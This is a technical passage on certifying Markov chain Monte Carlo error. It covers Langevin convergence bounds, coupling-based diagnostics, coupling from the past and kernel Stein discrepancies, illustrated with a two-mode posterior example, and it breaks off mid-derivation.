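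The first term measures how much the chain still depends on its start. If two copies of the chain use the same noise, strong log-concavity ensures that each step multiplies the gap between them by at most 1−mh. The second term is the discretization bias. The algorithm holds the gradient fixed during a step, while the diffusion updates it continuously as it moves a distance of roughly √(hd). Smoothness limits the resulting error to 1.65·M·√d·h^(3/2) per step. Because later steps shrink earlier errors, the accumulated error stays below 1/(mh) times this per-step bound.

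If the chain begins at the peak, the distance at the start is at most √(d/m), which is 3.16 here. An optimizer can find the peak, and the user can certify the result because every point θ is within ‖∇f(θ)‖/m of the peak.

If each term contributes half of a target error of W₂ = 0.1, the second term requires h = 9.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the first requires ln(63.2)/h steps, which is about 4.5 million. A better split reduces this to 1.9 million.

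Most of those steps come from the proof. In a later paper, Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2026), in *Improved Guarantees for Langevin Monte Carlo with Average Smoothness*, show that the same algorithm with h at most 1/M satisfies

$$D_K^2\le e^{-2mhK}D_0^2+\frac{(M_{\rm av}+m)\,hd}{2m}.$$

M_av is the average, over the coordinate axes, of the largest curvature along each axis, and it never exceeds M. Even with M_av = M = 10, about 29,000 steps now suffice for an error of 0.1, or about 11,000 if the step size decreases during the run. An earlier bound, used as a benchmark, would require 209,000. For logistic regression, M_av is 1/τ² plus the average of Σ_i x_ij²/4 over the d covariates j. If the covariates are so correlated that all their variation lies in one direction, M_av is 1.9 and the constant-step count falls to about 7,600.

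The new bound is still loose for easy posteriors, because it must also cover the worst posterior with the same m and M. Take a Gaussian with curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in the other nine. A chain that starts at its peak and uses h = 0.03 gets within 0.1 of the posterior after 34 steps, which we can check exactly because every point in the chain has a Gaussian distribution. But a computer evaluates 29,000 gradients of a small regression in seconds, so the certificate is practical.

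Bounding small probabilities takes far more steps. With a margin of 1, a W₂ error of 0.1 still allows an error of 0.01 in the probability of harm, because up to 1% of the paired draws can lie at least 1 apart. To reduce that to 10⁻⁶, W₂ must be at most 0.001, and the decreasing-step version then needs about 110 million steps for every independent draw.

For an extreme threshold, the analyst may not need a sampler. If the posterior over d coefficients is strongly log-concave with constant m, a coefficient exceeds its mean by t with probability at most e^(−mt²/2), and the mean lies within √(d/m) of the peak. Suppose d = 10, m = 1, the peak has θ₁ = 0, and harm means θ₁ > 9. Then the mean of θ₁ is at most 3.16, and the harm probability is at most e^(−5.84²/2), or 4 × 10⁻⁸. This certified bound takes one optimization and one eigenvalue to compute. It holds only if the posterior passes the curvature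 check, which the two-mode example fails.

### How the cost grows with dimension and conditioning

Other algorithms have better rates. *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known algorithms and adds a method that corrects a whole simulated path by rejection instead of correcting each step. A month later, *Accelerated High-Accuracy Sampling from a Warm Start* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) presented a sampler that moves along curved paths and occasionally bounces. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

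| Algorithm | Gradient evaluations | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted Langevin | κ/ε² for a W₂ error of ε√(d/m) | None |
| MALA | κ·d^(1/2) | A warm start, which costs about as much to compute |
| HMC | (κ + κ_H)·d^(1/4) | A limit on how fast the curvature changes, measured by κ_H |
| Path rejection (August 2026) | κ^(2/3)·d^(1/3) | None |
| Proximal bouncy particle sampler (September 2026) | κ^(1/2)·d^(1/4) | A warm start |

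For the last four, the number of gradients grows only with powers of log(1/ε), so an error of 10⁻⁶ takes a modest multiple of the gradients needed for an error of 10⁻¹. Finding a warm start, which is a starting distribution whose density is already within a moderate factor of the posterior's on average, can take more gradients than the sampling. For the bouncing sampler, the paper announces a companion method that finds one with about κ^(7/6)·d^(1/6) gradients. That is more than the sampling itself needs whenever κ is larger than d^(1/8), which is nearly always.

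MALA's d^(1/2) rate can't be improved when only m and M are known, and scaling arguments indicate that HMC's computation grows as d^(1/4) even for Gaussian posteriors.

Lower bounds that apply to every algorithm that evaluates f and its gradient are much weaker. For Gaussians, the best possible number of evaluations is roughly √κ·log d, up to a maximum of d. *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Zhou and Suzuki, 2026) proves that general strongly log-concave posteriors are harder. Even with κ = 2, a known peak and a warm start, the count must grow at least as fast as e^(c·(log d)^(1/3)) for some constant c > 0. The paper also cites an OpenAI preprint of September 2026 whose algorithm needs fewer evaluations than any fixed power of d.

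The proof adds a small random polynomial to a quadratic f. The polynomial depends only on the direction of θ and has terms of several high degrees. If the angle between two directions has cosine c, the values of a degree-p term in those directions have correlation c^p. A gradient evaluation therefore gives almost no information about the polynomial elsewhere. Posterior draws lie where each term takes a particular slightly negative value, and an algorithm that makes few evaluations almost never outputs such a point.

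In practice the difference from Gaussians is tiny. With c = 1, the lower bound is 11 in a million dimensions, while ln d is 14. The bound stays above ln d only beyond about 10⁴⁰ dimensions.

None of the last four rates in the table certifies a run. In the September paper, universal constants may change from line to line, and the notation hides powers of logarithms. For κ = d = 10, the formula κ^(1/2)·d^(1/4) gives 5.6 gradient evaluations. Three hidden factors of ln(dκ/ε) would make that about 1,900 at ε = 0.1, and a further constant of 50 would make it 93,000. The theorem as stated is compatible with all of these numbers. To get a certificate from these results, an analyst would have to work out every constant in the proof. The explicit bounds of Dalalyan and Karagulyan avoid this work, but they apply to an algorithm whose number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε².

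### Weaker conditions and the difficulty of checking them

Langevin methods also converge on some posteriors that are not log-concave. What they need is an isoperimetric inequality, which rules out bottlenecks. The Poincaré inequality with constant C requires

$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(g)\le C\;\mathbb E_\pi\|\nabla g\|^2\quad\text{for every smooth }g.$$

For two well-separated modes, C must be very large, because a function that is 0 on one mode and 1 on the other has a large variance and almost no gradient. The log-Sobolev inequality, which is stronger, replaces the variance of g with E[g² log(g²/E g²)] and C with 2C.

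Strong log-concavity implies both the Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities with C = 1/m. A bounded change to f can destroy log-concavity, but the log-Sobolev inequality still holds with a larger constant. The Poincaré inequality also holds for some distributions with heavier tails, such as the two-sided exponential.

The product C·M then takes the place of κ. For instance, *High-accuracy log-concave sampling with stochastic queries* (2026) gives an iteration count proportional to C·M·d, up to logarithms and an unstated constant. Zhou and Suzuki show that, under a log-Sobolev inequality alone, every algorithm needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to C·M. Under strong log-concavity, with a fixed dimension and a warm start, scaling with √κ is enough. Without any such inequality, the exponential lower bound of He and Zhang applies.

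C is the obstacle to a certificate. In the two-mode example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 across the barrier gives a lower bound on C of about 4.8 million, whereas N(0,1) alone has C = 1. Judging from a run stuck in the near mode, C would seem to be 1.

A proof can give a bound too weak to be useful even when the posterior's formula is fully known. Zhou and Suzuki study posteriors that put over half of their probability on two opposite caps of a sphere, where a Gaussian would put almost none. A parameter t sets how far out the caps lie. The standard argument about bounded changes to f shows only that 1/C is at least 1.5·e^(−4t²), which is 2 × 10⁻²⁸ at t = 4. With a long proof specific to this family, they show that 1/C is of order t·e^(−t²/2), or around 10⁻³ at the same t.

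### Models that usually fail the test

Hierarchical models, in which one unknown sets the spread of others, violate both curvature conditions. Suppose v has the prior N(0,9) and x, given v, has the prior N(0, e^v). Then

$$f(v,x)=\frac{v^2}{18}+\frac v2+\frac{x^2e^{-v}}{2}.$$

The curvature in the x direction is e^(−v), which grows without bound as v falls. The determinant of ∇²f is negative wherever |x| exceeds 0.47 times its standard deviation given v, so log-concavity fails in a region that holds 64% of the prior probability. The substitution x = e^(v/2)·z turns this prior into a Gaussian, but an observation of x brings the product e^(v/2)·z into the likelihood, so the analyst has to check log-concavity again and will often find that it fails.

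The guarantees fail for mixtures because of the barrier between modes, with one useful exception that Dalalyan and Karagulyan state in their 2017 paper. If the posterior is a known mixture of strongly log-concave pieces, the user can draw a piece with its correct probability, run Langevin steps within it, and keep the same guarantee. For the faulty part, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 exactly, so this procedure samples both modes correctly. In larger models, computing those probabilities is usually the hard part.

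Swapping two hidden units in a neural network leaves its output unchanged, so every good setting of the weights has a copy with those units swapped. If the posterior were log-concave, the midpoint between the two settings would have at least as high a density as they do. But the two units are identical at that midpoint, and the network usually fits worse there. The curvature also grows with the weights, so no global M bounds it.

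### The large-sample argument

More data can make the certificate worse even when the model meets its conditions. With 10,000 observations of ten uncorrelated covariates of unit variance, M for the logistic model is about 2,500. The provable m is still 1, because only the prior contributes curvature far from the peak. Each coefficient has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.02, so the user might want a W₂ error of 0.01. The 2026 bound with a constant step size then requires about a billion steps. Yet the posterior is easy to sample, because it is nearly Gaussian near its peak, with almost equal curvature in all directions.

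Belloni and Chernozhukov (2006), in *On the Computational Complexity of MCMC-based Estimators in Large Samples*, use this near-normality directly. They consider a sequence of problems in which both the sample size and the dimension grow, and rescale the parameter to a variable u centered near the peak. They assume that a ball around the center holds nearly all of the posterior probability. Inside it, the log-likelihood ℓ must stay close to a quadratic:

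$$\left|\ln\ell(u)+\tfrac12u^\top Ju\right|\le\epsilon_1+\tfrac12\,\epsilon_2\,u^\top Ju .$$

Here J is a matrix whose eigenvalues stay within fixed limits. The term ε₁ must shrink to zero, and so must ε₂ times the squared radius of the ball, which requires ε₂ to shrink faster than 1/d. The likelihood may still have jumps and small departures from log-concavity.

Under these conditions the posterior converges to a normal distribution in total variation. In the leading cases, a random-walk Metropolis chain needs on the order of d² steps after burn-in. The argument covers many models that fail the global curvature test, and it explains why MCMC often works well on large datasets.

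However, the theorem gives no numerical error bound for a single dataset, because it describes what happens as the sample grows, and the analyst usually has no proven values for ε₁, ε₂ or the probability outside the ball. The running time also assumes that the algorithm starts inside the ball, and the analysis doesn't cover the region outside. In the two-mode example, a ball around 0 either leaves out the far mode and misses 1% of the probability, or includes it and breaks the quadratic condition. If more data shrank the far mode to 10⁻⁴, the normal approximation would be accurate to 10⁻⁴ in total variation, but the harm probability would still be about 100 times a limit of 10⁻⁶.

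## Measuring sampling error with couplings and exact simulation

Drift conditions and curvature bounds are derived from the model's formula, and many posteriors don't allow a useful bound of either kind. A user can still run pairs of chains that share their random numbers and record how long each pair takes to meet. For some models, this also produces exact draws from the posterior.

### Why meeting bounds the distance

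The proofs by drift and minorization coupled a chain to a copy that started from the posterior, and bounded the chain's error by the chance that the two hadn't met. The reason is short and holds for any coupling in which each chain, taken alone, follows the sampler's ordinary rules. If X and Y are the positions of the two chains at some step, then for any event A,

$$\Pr(X\in A)-\Pr(Y\in A)\le\Pr(X\in A,\,Y\notin A)\le\Pr(X\ne Y).$$

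The largest value of the left side over all events is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Two independent Metropolis chains on a continuous space never land on exactly the same point, so the coupling has to make them meet. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé, 2017) describes a method from the 1990s for doing this. Suppose the chains are at x and y, with proposal densities p = N(x,1) and q = N(y,1).

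1. Draw X* from p and a uniform number W between 0 and 1. If W·p(X*) ≤ q(X*), both chains propose X*.
2. Otherwise, draw Y* from q with a fresh W until W·q(Y*) > p(Y*). The chains then propose X* and Y*.
3. Use one shared uniform number to accept or reject both proposals.

The second proposal still has density q, and no other method makes the two proposals equal more often. Chains 1 apart propose the same point with probability 0.62, but for chains 12 apart the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Once the chains meet, they make identical moves.

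### Coupling from the past

*Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics* (Propp and Wilson, 1996) uses couplings to draw exact samples from a chain's long-run distribution. The method runs a copy of the chain from every possible state and gives all the copies the same random numbers.

Suppose a chain has two states. From state 0 it stays or moves to state 1 with equal probability, and from state 1 it always moves to 0. In the long run it spends two thirds of its time in state 0. We can start one copy in each state and flip a single coin per step to move both. Heads sends both to 0, and tails makes them swap places. If we run them forward and stop when they meet, they always meet at 0, because only heads brings them together. The output is then 0 every time instead of two thirds of the time.

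Coupling from the past fixes the time of the output at 0 and moves the start backward. We toss a coin for the step from time −1 to time 0. If it is heads, both copies end in state 0, which is the output. If it is tails, we toss another coin for the step from time −2 to time −1, restart both copies at time −2, and reuse the earlier toss for the last step. Heads followed by tails brings the copies together in state 0 and then moves them to state 1, so the output is 1. If the copies still differ at time 0, we go back further. The output is 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which is exactly 2/3.

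The general argument uses an imaginary copy that has been running forever, so its distribution at time 0 is exactly the long-run distribution. When our copies started, one of them was in the same state as the imaginary copy, and both used the same random numbers from then on. Since all our copies end at the same point, the imaginary copy ends there too, and the output is an exact draw. The argument fails if the user draws all new random numbers at each restart, because this favors outcomes that bring the copies together quickly.

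Running a copy from every state is impossible for large models unless the updates preserve an order. The Ising model assigns +1 or −1 to each site of a grid and favors equal neighbors. A 32 × 32 grid has 2¹⁰²⁴ states. A Gibbs sampler sets a site to +1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{\theta s}}{e^{\theta s}+e^{-\theta s}},$$

where s is the sum of the four neighboring values and θ > 0 is the strength of the attraction. This probability rises with s. If one uniform number decides the update in every copy, a copy that has +1 wherever another copy does will keep that property. Every copy therefore stays between the one that started with +1 everywhere and the one that started with −1 everywhere. When those two meet, all the others have met as well, so the user runs only two chains. Doubling the start time at each attempt (−1, −2, −4, …) costs each chain fewer than four times as many steps as the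 shortest start that succeeds.

Some posteriors have this structure, such as that of a noisy black-and-white image with a prior that favors equal neighboring pixels. The data only push each pixel toward one color, which leaves the order intact. Exact simulation also works for some continuous models. Jacob and colleagues note that Murdoch and Green (1998) built an exact sampler for the pump-failure posterior that Rosenthal also analyzed. Most regression and hierarchical models have no useful order, and nobody has a practical way to follow every starting point at once for them.

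Where the method applies, it can't silently miss a mode, because copies that start in different modes must merge before it returns anything. Slow mixing therefore shows up as a run that doesn't end. On the 32 × 32 grid, Jacob and colleagues found that coupled pairs of Gibbs chains took more than a million sweeps on average to meet as θ approached its critical value.

Abandoning such runs introduces a bias because the output depends on the running time. If the user of the two-state chain gives up after one step and tries again, every completed run returns 0. With a limit of three steps, 0 comes up 71% of the time instead of 67%. In general, if a fixed limit discards a fraction δ of runs, the probability of any event among the completed runs can be off by as much as δ. To bound the probability of harm, the user can count every abandoned run as harm, which can only raise the estimate. Because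 the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a certified upper bound.

### Removing the starting bias with two chains

Jacob and colleagues need only two chains, which makes their method much more widely applicable, but it returns unbiased estimates instead of exact draws. Both chains start from the same distribution π₀, and X runs one step ahead of Y. They meet at time τ, the first t with X_t = Y_{t−1}. To estimate the posterior average of a function h, the user chooses a step k and computes

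$$H_k=h(X_k)+\sum_{t=k+1}^{\tau-1}\bigl(h(X_t)-h(Y_{t-1})\bigr).$$

Since Y_{t−1} has the same distribution as X_{t−1}, each term in the sum equals, on average, the change in the mean of h between steps t−1 and t. The mean at step k plus all later changes equals the limiting mean, which is the posterior mean of h. Every term is zero after the chains meet, so the sum has finitely many nonzero terms. The proof requires that the chain converge, that h have slightly more than two finite moments along the chain, and that the probability that the chains have not yet met fall geometrically.

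The user can run many such pairs on separate processors and average the results, but a single H_k can be extreme. Suppose both chains in the two-mode example start from the prior, which puts a tenth of its probability in the far mode. In 9% of pairs, X starts in the far mode and Y in the near one, and the chains take about 1.4 million steps to meet. With k = 0 and h the harm indicator, H_k is over a million for these pairs. Another 9% of pairs start the other way round and give about minus a million. On average these values cancel and leave 0.01, but the variance is very large. If k is above ten million, the sum is almost always empty and H_k is an ordinary draw.

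Atchadé and Jacob (2024), in *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, recommend setting k to a high quantile of observed meeting times and averaging H_t from t = k to t = 10k. They also warn against starting many runs and keeping those that finish first. In the two-mode example, this would tend to discard the pairs that started in different modes, because those are the slow ones.

### A bound from meeting times

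Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, use the meeting times to bound the distance to the posterior. Chain X now runs L steps ahead, and τ is the first t > L with X_t = Y_{t−L}. If π_k is the distribution of the chain after k steps, then

$$d_{TV}(\pi_k,\pi)\le E\left[\max\left(0,\left\lceil\frac{\tau-L-k}{L}\right\rceil\right)\right].$$

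The distance from π_k to π is at most the sum of the distances between successive distributions in the sequence π_k, π_{k+L}, π_{k+2L} and so on. The j-th of these distances is at most the probability that X_{k+jL} and Y_{k+(j−1)L} differ, which is the probability that τ > k + jL. The expression inside the expectation counts the values of j for which τ > k + jL. Neither chain has to start from the posterior.

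Suppose ten pairs need 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60, 80, 120 and 250 joint steps to meet. If we assume each pair needs the same number of joint steps at both lags, averaging the formula over the pairs gives the following estimates.

| Steps k | Estimated bound, L = 1 | Estimated bound, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 31 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the bounds in the lag-one column are useless because they exceed 1, and a total variation distance never does. A longer lag L uses fewer jumps and gives a tighter bound. Biswas and colleagues suggest raising L until the estimated bound at k = 0 is close to 1.

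Even with a long lag, the bound can be far above the true distance, because it depends on how well the chains are coupled. A loose bound is still valid, but it wastes computing time. Jacob and colleagues started chains from a Gaussian target, so the true error was zero, but with the proposal method above, the average meeting time still seemed to grow exponentially with the dimension. The growth was closer to linear when they used mirror images for proposals that didn't coincide. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) found that even the best practical couplings can be far from optimal for the Wasserstein version of the bound.

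### What finitely many meeting times leave out

The theorem bounds the distance by an expectation, but the user has only an average over the pairs that were run. In the table, the estimate is exactly 0 from step 250 on because no pair took longer to meet. The expectation is not 0, and nearly all of it could come from a few very long meeting times that didn't occur in the sample.

Biswas and colleagues demonstrate this on an equal mixture of N(−4,1) and N(4,1), with chains that start from N(10,1) and use a lag of 1. In 1,000 pairs, the chains always met quickly in the mode at 4. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, a few had one chain jump to the other mode before meeting its partner, and the estimated bounds were very different.

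The unbiased estimator fails in the same way. On this target, Jacob and colleagues estimated the probability of exceeding 3, which is about 0.421. From 1,000 pairs, with an average meeting time of 9, they obtained a 95% confidence interval of 0.799 to 0.816. Another 9,000 pairs gave an interval of −0.353 to 1.595, because a few took very long to meet. The estimator was unbiased throughout, but its sample variance was too small until the sample included one of these rare pairs.

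In the two-mode example, suppose all chains start from N(0,1). The two chains of a pair typically meet within a few steps, and a chain leaves the near mode only about once in 140 million steps. Well under one pair in a million therefore has a chain that crosses before the two meet. With a thousand pairs, the estimated bound falls to 0 within a few dozen steps, and the estimated harm probability is 0 with a standard error of 0. The theorem is still correct because the exact expectation is at least 0.01, but practically all of that expectation comes from rare pairs that take over a million steps to meet.

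A very long lag would expose the problem. With L equal to a million, when Y starts, X would be in the far mode in about five of every thousand pairs, and the estimated bound would be about 0.01, which is the true error. Running a thousand pairs at this lag takes a billion steps, and a user who has only seen chains meet quickly has no reason to choose it.

### Repairing the bound

A proven bound on the probability of long meeting times would close the gap. Jacob and colleagues show that the probability that the chains have not met by step n is at most C·κⁿ, for some κ < 1. This requires a drift condition toward a small set, and at least some fixed positive probability that the chains meet in the next step whenever both are in that set. They prove that C and κ exist but give no values, so the analyst would have to work them out.

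Suppose a proof establishes C = 10 and κ = 0.99 for the number of joint steps, and L = 1,000. At k = 500, the proof alone gives a bound of 0.066. If 10,000 simulated pairs all meet within 500 joint steps, then the chance of a longer meeting time is at most 0.0014, with a failure probability of one in a million. The proved tail limits the contribution from beyond 1,500 joint steps to 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the combined bound is about 0.0014, nearly fifty times smaller than the bound from the proof alone. But reaching 10⁻⁶ this way would take about 14 million pairs. In the two-mode example, the drift condition could only give a bound above 10⁶³ steps, so a tail derived from it would be useless.

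The other repair is to choose starting points that cover every mode. If the chains in the two-mode example start from the prior, 18% of pairs begin in different modes, so meeting times in the millions appear after only a few pairs. The starting distribution doesn't need the correct mode weights, but it must give each mode enough probability that some of the sampled chains start there. Jacob and colleagues got the correct answer on their target after widening the starting distribution to N(10,10²). The average meeting time rose from 9 to 769, and with a longer run their interval became 0.397 to 0.430.

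If the analyst can also prove how well the starts cover the posterior, an older method gives a certificate. Biswas and colleagues describe a bound published by Johnson in 1996. Suppose the posterior density is nowhere more than 1/(1−r) times the starting density. A fraction 1−r of the starting points then count as draws from the posterior. For two chains that start independently, without a lag, and meet at time T,

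$$d_{TV}(\pi_t,\pi)\le\frac{\Pr(T>t)}{1-r^2}.$$

The right side contains a probability instead of an expectation with no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its estimate. For the faulty part, the likelihood is at most 1 and the sound case alone contributes 0.891 to the normalising constant. If the chains start from the prior, 1−r is therefore at least 0.891, and the bound is at most 1.02 times the chance that they have not met. That chance falls below 0.001 after about seven million steps. If they start from N(0,1), the ratio of the densities grows without limit, so no r below 1 exists and the method gives no bound.

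An analyst who can prove such an r often doesn't need a Markov chain. Rejection sampling, which draws a part from the prior and keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood, gives exact posterior draws, and 90% of the attempts succeed. With 100 yes-or-no observations, almost no attempt would succeed, and r would be too close to 1 for Johnson's bound with two chains to help.

### Weights that measure other divergences

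Corenflos and Dau (2025), in *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, extend couplings to f-divergences. These average a convex function f of the ratio between two densities, and they include total variation, KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. The method runs M chains from a known distribution and gives each a weight proportional to the numerator of Bayes' rule divided by the starting density. It advances the chains in coupled pairs. When two chains meet, each takes the average of their weights, and then the chains that have met exchange partners. If the weights W_m sum to 1, the estimated bound on the divergence is

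$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f(M W_m).$$

As the chains mix, the weights become equal and this number falls to zero. It never rises from one step to the next, and the user doesn't need to choose a lag. The weights also correct the draws, because at every step the weighted average of any well-behaved function converges to its posterior average as M grows.

The bound holds only in the limit of many chains. Corenflos and Dau give a counterexample with a single chain, which always has weight 1, so the estimated divergence is 0 however bad the start. They prove that with M chains the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/M and also as the chains mix, but correcting for it requires the constants of a geometric convergence bound, which the user seldom knows.

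In the two-mode example, the method works well when many chains start from the prior. The weights are 1.1/M in the near mode and 0.1/M in the far one, and the estimated total variation distance is 0.09, exactly the distance between prior and posterior. The weighted harm probability is 0.01 from the first step, long before any chain crosses between modes. The method works poorly with 200 chains that start from N(0,1), because the weights are almost certainly equal to many decimal places and the estimated divergence is practically 0.

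Corenflos and Dau compared their method with the lagged bound on a logistic regression with 49 coefficients and on a model of changing volatility with 2,500 unknowns. Their bounds were looser on both, and in a separate Gaussian test they loosened further as the number of chains grew. One cause is that a chain averages its weight with only one partner at a time. *Multi-Marginal Couplings for Metropolis-Hastings* (2026) instead couples the chains in larger groups and averages the weights of all chains in a group that land on the same point. According to Corenflos and Dau, this brings the bounds much closer to the true values in the Gaussian test.

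### Comparing a biased sampler with an exact one

Some samplers, such as the unadjusted Langevin algorithm with a fixed step size, converge to the wrong distribution. In *Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings*, Biswas and Mackey (2021) bound this error by coupling the biased sampler with an exact one. Once both chains have reached their long-run distributions, the average squared gap between the chains is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between those distributions.

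For the target N(0,1) and a step size of 0.1, the Langevin update is Y′ = 0.9Y + 0.447ξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The chain X′ = 0.9X + 0.436ξ has exactly the target as its long-run distribution. If both chains use the same ξ, the gap D = Y − X follows D′ = 0.9D + 0.011ξ, and its root-mean-square size settles at 0.026, which is the exact Wasserstein-2 distance between the two long-run distributions. With independent noise, the gap would settle at 1.43, which is almost useless for measuring the bias.

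Biswas and Mackey apply the method to variational inference, to samplers that use only part of the data at each step, and to approximate MCMC for a linear regression in 50,000 dimensions. *Scalable couplings for the random walk Metropolis algorithm* (2022) uses it to check a Laplace approximation, which is a bell curve fitted at the posterior's peak, and obtains an upper bound close to a separately computed lower bound. Nontrivial bounds on total variation are harder to get in high dimensions, so a harm claim based on this method usually needs a margin.

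The exact chain must also have converged. In the two-mode example, an analyst could test the approximation N(0,1) by coupling a chain that targets it with a Metropolis chain that targets the posterior. If both start near 0, they propose the same points and accept or reject the same ones, so the measured gap is zero until the Metropolis chain crosses to the mode at 12.

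## Scoring a sample with a kernel Stein discrepancy

A kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) scores any finite set of points against the posterior, whatever method produced them, whereas couplings require control over the chains that produce the draws. Unlike R-hat, a KSD uses the posterior itself, through the gradient of its log density.

### Averages that must be zero under the posterior

Since log π(θ) is the log of the numerator of Bayes' rule minus log Z, and log Z is constant, the gradient s(θ) = ∇log π(θ) does not depend on Z. This gradient is called the score. In one dimension, Stein's identity says that

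$$\mathbb E_\pi\left[s(\theta)\,g(\theta)+g'(\theta)\right]=0$$

for every smooth function g that does not grow too fast. The reason is that π·(s·g + g′) is the derivative of π·g, so its integral is the difference between the values of π·g at the two ends of the line, and both are zero.

For N(0,1) the score is −θ. Taking g = 1 shows that θ averages to 0, and taking g = θ shows that 1 − θ² does too. If θ² averages 1.5 in a sample, 1 − θ² averages −0.5, which is evidence that the sample doesn't come from N(0,1).

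A Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over a whole class of functions g. The KSD builds this class from a kernel k(x,y), which measures how similar two points are. The kernel generates a space of functions in which g(x) is the inner product of g with k(x,·), and the class contains every g of norm at most 1. For each point x,

$$s(x)g(x)+g'(x)=\langle g,\xi_x\rangle,\qquad \xi_x=s(x)\,k(x,\cdot)+\partial_x k(x,\cdot).$$

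The average over the sample is the inner product of g with the mean of the ξ's. It is largest when g points in the same direction as that mean, and its value is then the mean's norm. Squaring the norm gives an average over all pairs of points:

$$\mathrm{KSD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k_\pi(x_i,x_j),$$

$$k_\pi(x,y)=s(x)s(y)\,k+s(x)\,\partial_y k+s(y)\,\partial_x k+\partial_x\partial_y k.$$

In several dimensions, k_π is the sum of this expression over the coordinates.

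We can work this out by hand for N(0,1) and the inverse multiquadric (IMQ) kernel k = (1+u²)^(−1/2), where u = x − y. The formula becomes

$$k_\pi(x,y)=\frac{xy}{(1+u^2)^{1/2}}-\frac{u^2}{(1+u^2)^{3/2}}+\frac{1-2u^2}{(1+u^2)^{5/2}}.$$

Each point x paired with itself contributes x² + 1, which is 2 for both points in the sample {−1, 1}. The pair (−1, 1) has u² = 4 and contributes −0.447 − 0.358 − 0.125 = −0.930, which counts twice. So KSD² = (4 − 1.860)/4 = 0.535, and the KSD is 0.73. Adding a point at 0 lowers the KSD to 0.34, while shifting the original sample to {0, 2} raises it to 1.12.

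Even exact draws do not score zero. For n independent draws from N(0,1), KSD² averages 2/n, so 1,000 draws typically score about 0.045.

### Which kernels detect non-convergence

A KSD is useful only if it can't shrink to zero while the sample stays far from the posterior. *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (Gorham and Mackey, 2017) shows that the usual kernels, including the Gaussian and Matérn kernels, whose values fall off quickly with distance, don't meet this condition in three or more dimensions, even when the target is a standard Gaussian.

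Their counterexample places n points at least 2·ln n apart in a ball of radius 2·n^(1/d)·ln n. The kernel is practically zero between any two of them, so only the terms pairing each point with itself remain. This makes the squared KSD at most about the squared radius divided by n, which shrinks to zero as n grows when d is 3 or more. With a million points in ten dimensions, the ball has radius 110 and the KSD is at most about 0.11. N(0,I) has more than 99.99% of its probability within 6 of the origin, but at most one of the million points lies there.

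The IMQ kernel, (c² + ‖x−y‖²)^β with β between −1 and 0, does not have this problem. Because it decays slowly, the class contains a g for which s·g + g′ grows without limit far from the origin. This function still averages to zero under the posterior, but its average over a sample with many distant points is large, which makes the KSD large. Gorham and Mackey prove that if the IMQ version goes to zero, the sample converges in distribution to the target.

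The theorem requires the score to change at a bounded rate and the target to be "distantly dissipative", which means that for any two points far enough apart, the difference between their scores pulls them together at least in proportion to their distance. Gaussian mixtures with a shared covariance qualify, including the two-mode example, and so do logistic regression posteriors with Gaussian priors. Heavy-tailed targets such as Student's t do not qualify because their score is bounded, and no kernel that vanishes at infinity works for them with this construction.

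In their experiments, the IMQ version was good at comparing samplers that converge to the wrong distribution. One of these has a tolerance setting that trades accuracy for speed. ESS was highest at the loosest tolerance they tried, 0.1, where the draws were clearly too spread out. The KSD was lowest at 0.01, where the draws looked most like the posterior. In another experiment, they took 500 points from a 25-dimensional Gaussian and shifted the first coordinate of each by a random amount between 0 and 1. A test based on the IMQ kernel detected the shift in all 400 simulations, compared with 2% for the same test with a Gaussian kernel.

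The sum over pairs becomes slow to compute for long runs. Scoring 50,000 draws of 51 coefficients took up to 400 seconds on 16 cores. *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021), a review, describes a faster version by Huggins and Mackey that replaces the full sum with random sampling and can still detect non-convergence.

### Turning the score into an error bound

Gorham and Mackey also use the IMQ KSD to bound the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is the sample's largest error in the expectation of any function whose greatest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. Like the Wasserstein distance, it bounds the harm probability only with a margin. With a margin of 6, the bound is 7/6 of this distance plus the sample's probability of exceeding 3.

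Every term in their bound is explicit except one constant, the Stein factor, which they say the user can work out from the proof. But the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/KSD). For the target N(0,1) with c = 1, β = −1/2 and a Stein factor of 1, it falls below 0.2 only if the KSD is below about 10⁻¹². Even with exact draws from the target, reaching a KSD that low would take a sample of more than 10²⁴. The bound is therefore a computable certificate in principle, but too weak to use.

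The Stein factor can weaken the bound further, because it can grow exponentially with the distance between modes (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020, *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*).

A sample with a KSD near zero can also have a badly wrong variance. Suppose a sample matches N(0,1) perfectly, and we move one millionth of its weight to the point 1,000. The KSD is then 10⁻⁶·√(1,000² + 1), or about 0.001, roughly the same as for two million exact draws, but the variance has doubled. An analyst who needs the average of an unbounded loss would need a separate argument to bound the tails.

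### Why a missing mode barely changes the score

A KSD covers infinitely many functions, so Matsui Smola's theorem about finite checklists doesn't rule it out. In the two-mode example it nevertheless misses the far mode almost completely. For a mixture of components p_k with weights w_k, the score is

$$s(\theta)=\sum_k \Pr(k\mid\theta)\,\nabla\log p_k(\theta),$$

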